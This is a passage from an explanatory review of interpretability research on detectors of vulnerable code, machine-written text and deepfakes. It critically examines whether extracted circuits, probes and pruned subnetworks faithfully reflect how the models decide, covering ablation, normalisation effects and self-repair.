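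The layer 11 result is harder to interpret. With that layer ablated, the model labelled 6% of the flawed functions and 35% of the safe ones vulnerable, assuming it always gave one of the two labels. If the ablation had only removed information about flaws, the model would have flagged both groups at about the same rate, so the ablation must also have distorted the verdicts in some other way.

One ablation result counts against the claim that the model detects flaws by the absence of safe code. If the model answers "vulnerable" when its five supposed safety detectors find no safe code, ablating one of these heads should produce more "vulnerable" answers. Ablating the one in layer 0 instead made the model miss 38% of the flawed functions it had caught before, and wrongly flag only 5% of the safe ones. The result isn't conclusive, because zero ablation can do damage by inserting false information.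 Al Atiiq and colleagues report no ablation of the other four heads.

The model also seems to default to "safe", whereas detection by absence would require it to default to "vulnerable". On the figures above, it labelled about four in five of the 472 functions safe, and every ablation in the table harmed "vulnerable" labels more than "safe" ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the model as defaulting to "vulnerable" in one place and as neutral or safe by default in another.

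Another of their experiments points to a different layer. They injected the average activations for safe functions into the model while it read flawed ones. This flipped over 45% of verdicts at layer 14, the most of any layer, and less than 20% in layers 0 to 9. They did not ablate layer 14. Injecting a strong "safe" signal shows where the model can be pushed towards an answer, which may not be where it normally reaches one.

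### What the 16% counts

Al Atiiq and colleagues say that detection uses only 16% of "model capacity". The figure comes from Circuit Tracer's graph for a single function with a buffer overflow. Of the 9,944 nodes they examined, 1,597 (16.1%) were active, including 414 in layer 0 and 19 in layer 25.

The 16% is a share of nodes, which are mostly features, and not of the model's parameters, because the calculation leaves out the weights that produce those features. It also comes from a single input, so it can show at most that the other 84% of nodes were unused on that input.

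A node can also be active without affecting the verdict, and many of the 1,597 nodes may only process the function's syntax. Al Atiiq and colleagues present a diagram with 405 nodes as the circuit for this function.

Testing for sufficiency requires running the 1,597 nodes (or the 405) with everything else ablated and comparing the verdicts with the full model's. They report no such test, so there is no faithfulness score and the graph remains a hypothesis about where a circuit might be.

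### Information that a model has but does not use

A stricter test of a code detector is whether it can tell a flawed function from its fixed version. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave such pairs to 68 language models. Of these, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would if the two verdicts were independent. The verdicts depended mostly on code that both versions shared. Gemma-2-9b-it, a larger relative of the model that Al Atiiq and colleagues studied, ranked the flawed version above the fixed one about as often as chance would predict.

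Cichoń and Dmitruk then trained linear probes on the models' activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. On pairs of nearly equal length, the typical probe ranked the flawed version higher 78% of the time. The probes relied largely on code that fixes tend to add. When a fix had removed code, they ranked the flawed version higher only about 55% of the time.

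The activations thus contained information about the fix that the models' answers did not reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not test whether the models use this information. Finding a signal in a network therefore does not show that the network's output depends on it, which is important for the evidence on machine-written text.

### Machine-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, built their detector from a linear probe and BERT, which they left exactly as its original training had made it. They used 3,750 human texts and 3,750 machine-written ones for each of six text generators, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. BERT puts a special token at the start of every text, and they recorded that token's vector after each of the 12 layers. Each vector has 768 numbers, which makes 9,216 activations per text. The detector's score is

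s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉₂₁₆z₉₂₁₆

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, rescaled so that each has an average of zero, and b and the w's are numbers learned from labelled texts. The text counts as machine-written if s is positive.

To find the important activations, Blicharz and Grunwald trained a separate probe with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which forces most of them to zero. They did this 15 times on different parts of the data and called an activation stable if its weight was nonzero at least 12 times. Between 45 and 62 activations were stable, depending on the generator.

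| Generator | Stable activations | Accuracy, all 9,216 | Accuracy, new probe on stable ones | Verdicts flipped by swapping | Flipped by random swaps | Accuracy lost to ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 60 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 |
| MPT | 52 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 45 | 97.1% | 93.4% | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 |
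| LLaMA | 48 | 98.6% | 96.0% | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 62 | 90.5% | 86.5% | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 |

A new probe that reads only the stable activations keeps most of the accuracy. Blicharz and Grunwald also ran a test closer to the usual sufficiency test, in which they kept the original probe and mean-ablated everything outside the stable set. Accuracy was about 82% to 97%, which is 0.4 to 4.7 points lower than with the new probe.

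Each swap took a human text and replaced the activations selected in that run (53 to 92 of them) with those from a machine-written text of the same kind, such as another news article. In one example, the detector's probability that a human news article was machine-written rose from 0.7% to 65.4%. The swaps flipped the detector's verdict on only 1% to 8% of human texts, but this was 10 to 16 times the rate for random sets of activations of the same size. Swapping in the other direction flipped 0.65% to 5.74% of machine-written texts, 7 to 12 times the random rate.

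Yet mean-ablating the selected activations lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points for five of the six generators, because the other activations carry enough of the same information to decide most cases by themselves. A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose negative scores mean "human", and a human text scores −6, with −2 from the selected activations and −4 from the rest. Ablation sets the selected part to zero and leaves −4, while swapping in +2 from a machine-written text gives −2, so the verdict is "human" either way. For a borderline text that scores −3, with −2 from the selected activations and −1 from the rest, ablation leaves −1, which is still "human", but swapping gives +1 and flips the verdict.

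### A signal in BERT, but not a path through it

Blicharz and Grunwald ran BERT once on each text, saved the activations, and made the swaps and ablations on the saved values before passing them to the probe. Editing an activation in layer 3 therefore left the saved values for layers 4 to 12 unchanged, whereas the same edit made while BERT was running would have changed the activations in those layers too.

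The effect of a swap therefore follows from the probe's formula, since replacing activations z with z′ changes the score by the sum of w · (z′ − z) over the selected activations. The selection procedure had already picked activations that help separate human-written from machine-written texts, so we would expect swapping them to flip more verdicts than swapping random ones.

Blicharz and Grunwald found a small set of places in BERT where a signal about authorship can be read. They did not trace how BERT's heads and MLP blocks produce the signal, and the stable set has no edges. There is also no evidence that BERT uses the signal, since nobody had trained it to detect anything. The "under 1%" figure is the share of recorded activations that a probe needs, and BERT's layers still have to run as usual to produce those activations.

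A signal can also be read from other activations. When Blicharz and Grunwald ranked activations by how well each one alone separated the two classes, the top-ranked activations were mostly different from these. The stable sets also overlapped little between generators, though activations chosen without using one family of generators still gave 76% to 94% accuracy on that family.

It is not clear what the activations respond to. For five of the six generators, average word length had the strongest link with an activation, but some of these activations rose with longer words and others fell. The strongest link accounted for only 29% of the variation.

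In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b as a detector. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the fine-tuned model's residual stream, then trained a simple classifier on those features. They did the same with the original Gemma-2-2b.

On one collection of unfamiliar texts, the fine-tuned detector gave a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one 85.6% of the time. The classifier that used the detector's features reached 83.1%, and the one that used the original model's features reached 94.2%. The fine-tuned detector evidently made poor use of a signal the original model already contained. So probing an untuned model may be a poor way to learn what a fine-tuned detector relies on.

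Many of the strongest features were very specific. In a dataset of peer reviews, one feature fired on double colons after bold headings. It appeared in 11 human reviews and in more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. An auditor can use such features to see what a classifier responds to, but Dugan and colleagues did not trace the circuits that compute them. Descriptions of these features can help developers find weaknesses in a detector, but can also help people evade it.

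### Faked photographs of faces

In *Uncovering Critical Features for Deepfake Detection through the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Al Amin, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained four image networks to tell real faces from deepfakes, which are images that AI has generated or altered. They pruned each network over several rounds, and in each round they trained it, deleted the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, and trained it again. The table shows accuracy on OpenForensics, the larger of their two datasets.

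| Network | Weights before pruning | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy with 80% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 15,000 | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| CNN-5 | 300,000 | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| XceptionNet | Not given | 96.2% | 96.1% |

If half the test images are real, guessing would score 50%, and MesoNet's lead over guessing fell by about half, from 12.6 points to 6.2. Al Amin and colleagues describe this as keeping about 90% of its original accuracy. The larger networks lost almost no accuracy, but they also had far more weights. A fifth of ResNet-18 is 2.34 million weights, 156 times as many as MesoNet has in total.

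On a smaller dataset of video frames from FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, ResNet-18 scored 83% with 80% of its weights removed. Al Amin and colleagues say that this beats the unpruned network, but elsewhere they report 85.3% accuracy for the unpruned network on these frames.

They also tested whether the choice of weights carries over from one dataset to another, by pruning networks on OpenForensics and then training the remaining weights on the video frames. With 60% of the weights removed, ResNet-18 scored 85.6% and CNN-5 scored 76.1%, each within half a point of its full network. With 80% removed, the scores were 83.7% and 74.5%.

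### Why retraining changes the question

Suppose the original network recognises deepfakes mainly by the texture of the cheeks, and less by reflections in the eyes. The weights for reflections happen to be larger, so pruning deletes most of the weights for cheek texture. Further training then strengthens the response to reflections until the pruned network is as accurate as the original. But it works differently, so studying it would give us the wrong explanation of how the original detects deepfakes.

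A retrained subnetwork therefore shows that a certain number of connections is enough to learn the task. To find out which connections the original network relied on, researchers would have to keep the subnetwork's original weights, ablate all other connections, and compare its answers with the full network's on each image. Comparing accuracy would not be enough, because two networks that are each right on 94.3% of images could still disagree on as many as 11.4% of them if they made their mistakes on different images.

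This would be true even if Al Amin and colleagues had followed the lottery ticket procedure exactly. But the algorithm they print leaves out Frankle and Carbin's reset to the starting weights. It deletes weights and continues training from the current values. Their results are therefore evidence about pruning, but not a direct test of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

It is also unclear how much the choice of surviving weights matters. Al Amin and colleagues compared their gradual pruning with pruning in one step, but not with pruning at random. In the transfer test at 80% pruning, ResNet-18 scored 83.7% with the gradual method and 83.3% with the one-step method. The gap for MesoNet was larger, 59.3% against 55.9%. If a random fifth of ResNet-18's weights could learn the task nearly as well, we would learn little about deepfakes by studying the weights that survived.

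They investigated the mechanism using heat maps that show which areas of an image most affect the output. For ResNet-18, they report that these are much the same areas of the cheeks and eyes before and after pruning. In their introduction, however, they say that pruned models shift towards fine-grained traces of manipulation. The maps can't show which account is right, because two networks can respond to different features in the same area of a cheek.

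In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) looked instead for features in a deepfake detector built on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. Some features tracked how warped or blurred a face was, and they also responded to genuine photographs with these defects added. Sahoo and Junkin used only 500 images, reported no accuracy on new ones, and did not extract a circuit.

### What these results support

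When Gemma-2-2b checks code, its correct warnings depend heavily on the middle layers, and probably on 20 particular neurons in layer 7. There isn't enough evidence to conclude that it works by detecting missing safety checks, or that 84% of the model is irrelevant to the task.

For machine-written text, the evidence suggests that a general language model already contains a strong signal about authorship, and that a few dozen activations capture most of it. But a school whose detector is a fine-tuned BERT cannot assume that the detector uses those activations.

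A company that wants a deepfake detector for phones could expect a large image network to still detect deepfakes with only a fifth of its weights, at least on images like those in the tests. But the company could not use the remaining weights to explain why the full network flagged a particular photograph.

These percentages don't give a general figure for how much of its network a detector uses. The 16% is a share of the nodes active on one input, the under-1% figure is a share of the numbers a probe reads, and the 20% is a share of the weights left for retraining. The closest is the 15% of nodes in Zhang's class circuits, because Zhang ran those circuits with the model's own weights and ablated the other nodes.

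## Can a circuit get the right answers in a way the model does not?

Suppose a search finds 30 nodes in the code detector that give the same labels as the full model when everything else is ablated. Those nodes may be the mechanism the detector uses, or the search may have built a new mechanism out of parts that do other jobs in the full network. Even 100 nodes have more than 10³⁰ subsets, and one of those subsets might give the right answers by accident.

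### Circuits in networks that have learned nothing

The clearest demonstration comes from networks with random weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) left small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask, which kept some weights and set the rest to zero. The mask raised one network's accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10%, which is no better than guessing, to 95.3%. On small photographs in ten categories, another masked random network reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4% for the same network with trained weights. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is a kind of training.

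In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) did the same on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. Their algorithm scores every random weight, uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusts the scores but never the weights. Inside a large random network, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than ResNet-34, a standard trained classifier, and matched its accuracy.

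They also explain why such subnetworks should exist. Let q be the chance that a given subnetwork happens to have weights close to those of a good classifier, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them works is then roughly

(1 − q)^S

Suppose q is one in a billion. A network with 30 weights has about a billion subnetworks, so the chance that none works is about 34%. With 40 weights there are about a trillion, and if q stays the same, the chance is practically zero. (The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights.)

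We know these masks did not uncover anything the network was already doing, because the full network cannot do the task. In a trained detector, the circuit and the full model both give right answers, so we can't tell from accuracy whether they work in the same way. However, these masks switched individual weights, and even the digit classifier had 266,000 of them. Most circuit searches switch nodes or edges, so they have fewer combinations to choose from. The results therefore show that a search can build a solution, but not that searches in trained models do so.

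### Circuits in trained models

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for evidence in trained models by repeating Gao and colleagues' work on a smaller scale. The models had two layers and had learned from simple stories. None was a detector, but each task was close to a choice between two answers:

- Complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
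- Complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her".
- End a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

The main result was mostly confirmed. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, but on the third, only two of the three sparse models did. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

Drori then examined whether the circuits worked in the same way as the models. Gao and colleagues had used mean ablation, but Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. The pronoun task needed about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. Drori later suggested that the larger circuits might have been more faithful, so the failures below may not all apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits.

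The first experiment changed the pronoun task into nonsense. The circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Training on ordinary stories would not teach a model to write this. Yet Drori's search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that produced the nonsense words with more than 95% accuracy.

The model already registers whether a name is male or female, so the search probably only had to connect that signal to nodes that happen to favour "is" or "when". The nonsense task also needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring. Other studies could use this as a simple control by checking that the circuit for a real task is clearly smaller than the circuit for a nonsense version of the same task.

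Comparing the nonsense circuit with the full model would immediately reveal the problem. The next two problems are harder to notice because they arose on tasks the models can do.

### Missing steps and changed roles

In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. Drori's circuit for the pronoun task kept some of that head's value nodes, which carry the information it copies, but none of the query or key nodes, which determine which tokens it attends to. In the circuit, the head therefore spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence.

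It still worked, because the remaining value nodes fire strongly on names and very weakly on other words. Averaging them over the sentence gives a weak but usable signal of the name's gender. The circuit therefore gets the right answer without finding the name, a step the full model performs.

A circuit for the code detector could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the full model responds to a length check on the buffer that a function is about to fill, while the circuit responds to a length check anywhere in the function. The two would give the same answers until someone tested a function that checks the wrong buffer.

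Nodes can also change roles when the rest of the network is missing. In one of the circuits for choosing "him" or "her", a node has negative activations on female names, but in the full model it has positive activations on male names. A missing constant could explain this. Suppose the node receives +1 for any name and −1 for a female name, so its activation is 1 for male names and 0 for female ones. If ablation removes the +1, the activations become 0 and −1. The node still separates the two groups, so this kind of change does little harm.

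Two of Drori's other examples are more serious. In the circuit, one node indicates the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation at the last token does not depend on that name. In the punctuation circuit, another node detects questions, but it does not detect them in the full model. Someone who interpreted this node from the circuit alone would report a question detector that the model does not have. Researchers can check for this problem by running the circuit and the full model on the same inputs and comparing each node's activations.

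### What a necessity test can catch

Gao and colleagues' necessity test addresses part of this worry. Ablating the circuit's parts made the model do far worse on the task, but it should have done little damage if the search had assembled the circuit from parts the model does not need.

But a circuit can pass this test and still work differently from the model. The full model presumably needs the value nodes in the pronoun circuit, so ablating them would worsen its performance. The model also uses the head's query and key nodes, which the circuit lacks, and the test doesn't check nodes outside the circuit.

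Drori tried to test for such omissions by ablating the nodes of the full model one at a time, ranking them by how much damage this did, and counting how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But Drori was not convinced the test was fair, because many of the missing nodes had activations with no clear meaning. These nodes may only keep the activations in later layers within their usual range.

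Gao and colleagues also argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. Ablation can push a model into unusual states, but they expect such states to harm its performance much more often than improve it. This is plausible for a randomly chosen ablation, but a mask search tries many ablations and keeps the ones that help, so it could find the rare exceptions.

Methods that do not train a mask on the task may be less prone to this problem. Drori expects attribution graphs, like the one Al Atiiq and colleagues made for the code detector, to be more faithful because pruning them does not directly optimise the model's output. Drori did not test this.

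The results also don't count against sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) interprets single weights instead. It used sparse models from Gao and colleagues and from Drori, and found that a substantial share of their nonzero weights were interpretable, which was not true of dense models.

### A rule that fails on new inputs

Drori's most worrying result comes from the task of choosing "him" or "her". Every prompt used in the search had one male and one female name, so matching the pronoun to the first name and choosing the opposite gender to the second name both give the right answer. The second rule fails when both names have the same gender.

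| Prompt | Right answer | Full model's average probability for the right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | 89% on prompts of this kind | him | him |
| "when rita went to the shop, mia urged" | her | 81% on prompts of this kind | her | him |

Drori ran the search 100 times on the same model, varying the starting mask and the order of examples. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule. The full model does well on those prompts, so it must rely mainly on something else.

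The full model is slightly worse on same-gender prompts, so the second name may also have some influence on it. If so, the search produced a circuit that relies entirely on a minor influence in the full model.

Measuring faithfulness only on prompts with one male and one female name would not have revealed the problem, even if some of those prompts had been held back for testing, because the wrong rule works on all of them. The test has to include a kind of input that the search did not use and on which the possible rules give different answers.

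Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a test of this kind when it correctly predicted two errors in the full model. In a later version of their paper, they add that dense models of similar ability also make one of these errors, closing a very long nested list with too few brackets. Such tests are limited because somebody has to think of the right inputs.

For a vulnerability detector, the obvious alternative rule is to judge a function by its length. Testing the circuit and the full detector on short flawed functions and long safe ones would show whether the circuit relies on length more than the detector does.

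### How normalisation props up small circuits

Transformers contain a step that can make a small circuit look stronger than it is. Before each attention layer and MLP block, and again before the final output, a normalisation layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Leaving out some details, it computes

x / s

where x is the vector in the stream and s is the typical size of its entries. If ablation makes x smaller, s becomes smaller too, and the layer amplifies whatever is left.

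Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 1.0. Many other nodes also write to the stream, and s is 10, so the signal after normalisation is 1.0 / 10 = 0.1. Now suppose a circuit keeps one of the ten nodes and ablates almost everything else, which reduces s to 1. The signal is still 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, although the circuit has only a tenth of the original evidence.

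Zhou and colleagues deliberately amplified their masked random networks. The more weights a mask removed from a layer, the more they scaled up the rest. In their deepest network, this raised accuracy on the small photographs from 65.3% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% the network reached with trained weights.

One remedy is to freeze the normalisation. For each input, researchers record s in the full model and use that value in the circuit. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 0.1 / 10 = 0.01. When Drori did this, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so much of the original circuits' small size had been due to amplification.

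However, freezing the normalisation did not reliably prevent the wrong rule. Circuits found with it frozen did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one, which surprised Drori. The search settings may partly explain this. Drori tuned them once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so one lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run.

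Zhang found the same loophole in image classifiers. With frozen normalisation, circuits that had learned from the true labels lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy in the dense model, but only 11.3 points in the model with 90% of its weights removed. Amplification therefore helped the dense model's circuits more, which could distort a comparison of circuit sizes.

Exact freezing also made the search unstable. Mean ablation sometimes produced a vector much larger than the one in the full model. Dividing it by the full model's smaller s left it far too large, and the numbers could grow until the calculation failed. Nine of Zhang's circuits ended up with no nodes at all. Zhang's solution, a clamp, divides by the larger of the two values:

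x / max(s in the full model, s in the circuit)

If s is 10 in the full model and 1 in the circuit, the clamp divides by 10, which prevents amplification. If s is 50 in the circuit instead, the clamp divides by 50, which keeps the numbers from getting too large.

On 20 categories, circuits in a model with 90% of its weights removed were 0.3 percentage points larger than the dense model's circuits with the clamp, and 2.3 points smaller without it. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, but a researcher who ignored normalisation might have concluded that pruning simplifies circuits. A clamped circuit also needs the full model to supply a value of s for every input, so it cannot work as a smaller, standalone detector.

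### Rewarding a circuit for being right

A circuit can also differ from the model if the search aims for the correct answers instead of the model's own. Gao and colleagues trained their masks to produce the correct continuation, whether or not the full model would have produced it. This makes little difference if the model is nearly always right, but if it makes mistakes, the search can lower its loss by finding a circuit that corrects them.

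The toy detector answers "vulnerable" when its score is above 2, and part d always lowers the score by 0.5. Suppose a flawed function scores 1.8, so the detector misses the flaw. With zero ablation, a circuit that leaves out only d would score 2.3 and catch it. A search that uses the true labels is therefore more likely to leave out d, even though d affects the detector's verdicts.

In Zhang's tests, some circuits were more accurate than the model they came from. In the classifier with 90% of its weights removed, circuits that had learned from the true labels separated their category from the rest with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model. The circuits must therefore have disagreed with the model on at least 7.8% of the images.

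Zhang also trained circuits to give wrong answers, such as "alligator" for any photograph of a pizza. Using 19% of the dense model's nodes, these circuits followed the false rule on 92.9% of new images. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, so there was no rule to learn, accuracy on new images was 52.5%, close to chance.

Judging by the random labels, a mask cannot make the network give arbitrary answers to new images. But the model can already tell pizzas from other objects, and a mask can connect that ability to the wrong output, much as in Drori's nonsense task.

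Zhang's remedy is to train each circuit on the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, so that training does not reward the circuit for correcting them. Edge Pruning also trains on the full model's output.

This remedy doesn't ensure that the circuit reaches its decisions the same way as the model. On prompts with one male and one female name, Drori's wrong rule nearly always gives the answer that the full model ranks higher, so training on the model's answers to those prompts would not have ruled it out.

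### Varying what is ablated

Most searches ablate everything outside the circuit at once, so they can select ablations whose effects cancel out. In the toy detector, for example, the effects of zero-ablating c and d cancel, so the circuit of a and b scores the full 4.0.

A commenter on Drori's post reported seeing similar cancellations when pruning large graphs of a language model's computations, and suggested ablating only some of the parts outside the circuit at a time. Researchers can choose these parts at random or with an adversary, which is a second search for the choice that most harms the circuit's performance. In the toy detector, the adversary could ablate c and leave d on, which lowers the score to 3.5 and exposes the cancellation.

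The commenter says this also makes freezing the normalisation unnecessary. This is probably because the adversary can leave many of the other parts on, which brings s back towards its usual value and removes the amplification.

An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs. The commenter's group, which uses adversarial ablation to train a method for dividing up a network's weights, therefore requires the adversary to use the same ablations across a whole batch of inputs.

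The commenter gave no results for Drori's circuits. Adversarial ablation should make it harder for a circuit to succeed through a lucky combination of ablations, but it might still accept a circuit that uses the wrong rule for choosing "him" or "her". On prompts with one male and one female name, the parts that follow the right rule favour the same pronoun as the circuit, so the adversary would gain little by leaving them on. The test would still need prompts in which both names have the same gender.

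## Are the parts left out of a circuit really unused?

Suppose a search finds a circuit that has a fifth of the code detector's nodes and gives the same answers as the full model. This shows that the detector can produce those answers without the other four fifths. Those nodes may still affect its answers whenever they are on, or take over when something in the circuit fails.

### A detector with two alarms

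Suppose two parts of the code detector respond to buffer overflows. Part A responds to copying functions that don't check lengths, and part B responds to buffers smaller than the data going into them. The detector outputs "vulnerable" if either part fires, and both fire on every overflow in the test set.

Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing because the other still fires. Ablating both makes the detector miss every overflow.

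A greedy search such as ACDC might test A first, find no change, and leave it off. Only B can then trigger the detector, so the search keeps B. The resulting circuit contains B alone and is perfectly faithful on the test set. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

EAP does worse because it estimates the effect of each part while the other is still on. Both effects are zero, so the estimates give no reason to keep either part. A learned mask keeps one part and drops the other because keeping both would increase the size penalty. The starting values of the switches can determine which part it keeps.

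The omission matters on a function that sets off only A. The full detector catches that flaw, and the circuit misses it.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalise this example in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by describing a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. An OR gate needs any one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The two alarms form an OR gate, and the toy detector from earlier sections is an ADDER gate because its score is a plain sum.

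To test search methods, they built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads feed one node. Each head outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. If x is the sum of the heads' outputs, the node computes

AND: max(0, x − 1)

OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

ADDER: max(0, x)

The corrupted value of each head is zero, which gives these outputs:

| Gate | Both heads clean | One clean, one corrupted | Both corrupted |
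|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Most circuit searches use noising, which means putting corrupted values into a run on the clean input. Corrupting one head this way changes the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, so noising cannot recover a whole OR gate.

Denoising puts clean values into a run on the corrupted input. Restoring one head moves us from the last column to the middle one, which changes the output for the OR and ADDER gates but not for the AND gate. For the code detector, we would run the model on a safe function, insert activations from a flawed one, and see which are enough to trigger the detector.

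Chen and colleagues therefore use a version of ACDC that adds the changes in KL divergence from noising an edge and from denoising it, and keeps the edge if the total reaches the threshold. In the detector with two alarms, denoising either part raises the alarm, so the search keeps both.

Running noising and denoising separately also helps identify the gates. An edge is classified as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because a much larger noising circuit would include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and these would be misclassified as AND.

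They did not test EAP-IG, which should partly avoid EAP's problem. As the input moves from corrupted to clean, x in the OR gate rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 until x reaches 1, and 0 after that. If x rises evenly, the average gradient over five steps is 0.4, so both heads get a nonzero score.

### Does combining them help?

Chen and colleagues tested the combined approach with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small. They used three tasks, none of which is a detection task: supplying a name, giving a valid end year, and completing phrases like "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself". The team compared circuits with equal numbers of edges, from 100 to 5,000.

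Ablating a combined circuit damaged the model more than ablating a noising circuit of the same size, especially with EAP. We would expect this if the combined circuits contain backups that noising misses. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. With Edge Pruning and 1,000 edges on the name task, the average number of edges that differed between two circuits fell by about 90.

Combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful, except with EAP, where the combined circuits were more faithful. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore often see no reason to use the combined method.

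On the name task, the OR edges into a node almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several heads that all detect a repeated name, while the AND edges mostly came from heads with different functions. This supports the view that OR edges are backups.

They also found that ablating a single OR edge made little difference, but this is weaker evidence. They classified an edge as OR only if noising had not found it, so the result nearly follows from the definition. The proportions of the three gates also depend on the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of each, while Edge Pruning found far fewer AND and OR edges than ADDER edges, so these counts don't show how redundant GPT-2 Small is.

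### The history of self-repair

Researchers had already found backups in trained models by accident. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in 2022, three heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers added the eight most influential of these backup heads to the circuit. They suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

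Dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated its layers one at a time while it completed factual statements. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two changes made up for about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warned that a part can be important even if ablating it has little effect.

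*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examines individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. It compares how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next word with how much that score falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

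Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation amplifying what remained after the ablation, which requires no backup component.

### Backups or counterweights?

More recent work disagrees about what the compensating parts do before anything is ablated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant backups, which look irrelevant as long as the primary parts work. Their method ablates each head twice, once with the primary heads on and once with them off, and scores it by

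effect with the primary heads off − effect with the primary heads on

If A is the primary part in the detector with two alarms, B scores 1 − 0 = 1, while an irrelevant part scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the name task in GPT-2 Small. Ablating the three primary heads lowered the model's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the known backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The score ranked a random known backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the score requires someone to choose the primary heads first.

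In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts are active even before ablation. Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to a detector's score, another part subtracts a quarter of whatever the core adds, and everything else adds 2. The score is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. Ablating the core removes both the 4 and the −1, so the score falls by only 3. The smaller drop makes it look as if a backup has switched on, even though none has.

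Ahmad and colleagues' main task is close to detection, since four language models had to label statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually changed these neurons' activation from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict.

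A backup that switches on would contribute little at first and then jump. Instead, the contributions changed roughly along straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the core's normal activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the activation for the opposite answer. "Own" is the part's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is the slope of its contribution against λ. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens.

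Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The share of counterweights may be different among other parts, because the tested parts were chosen for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity.

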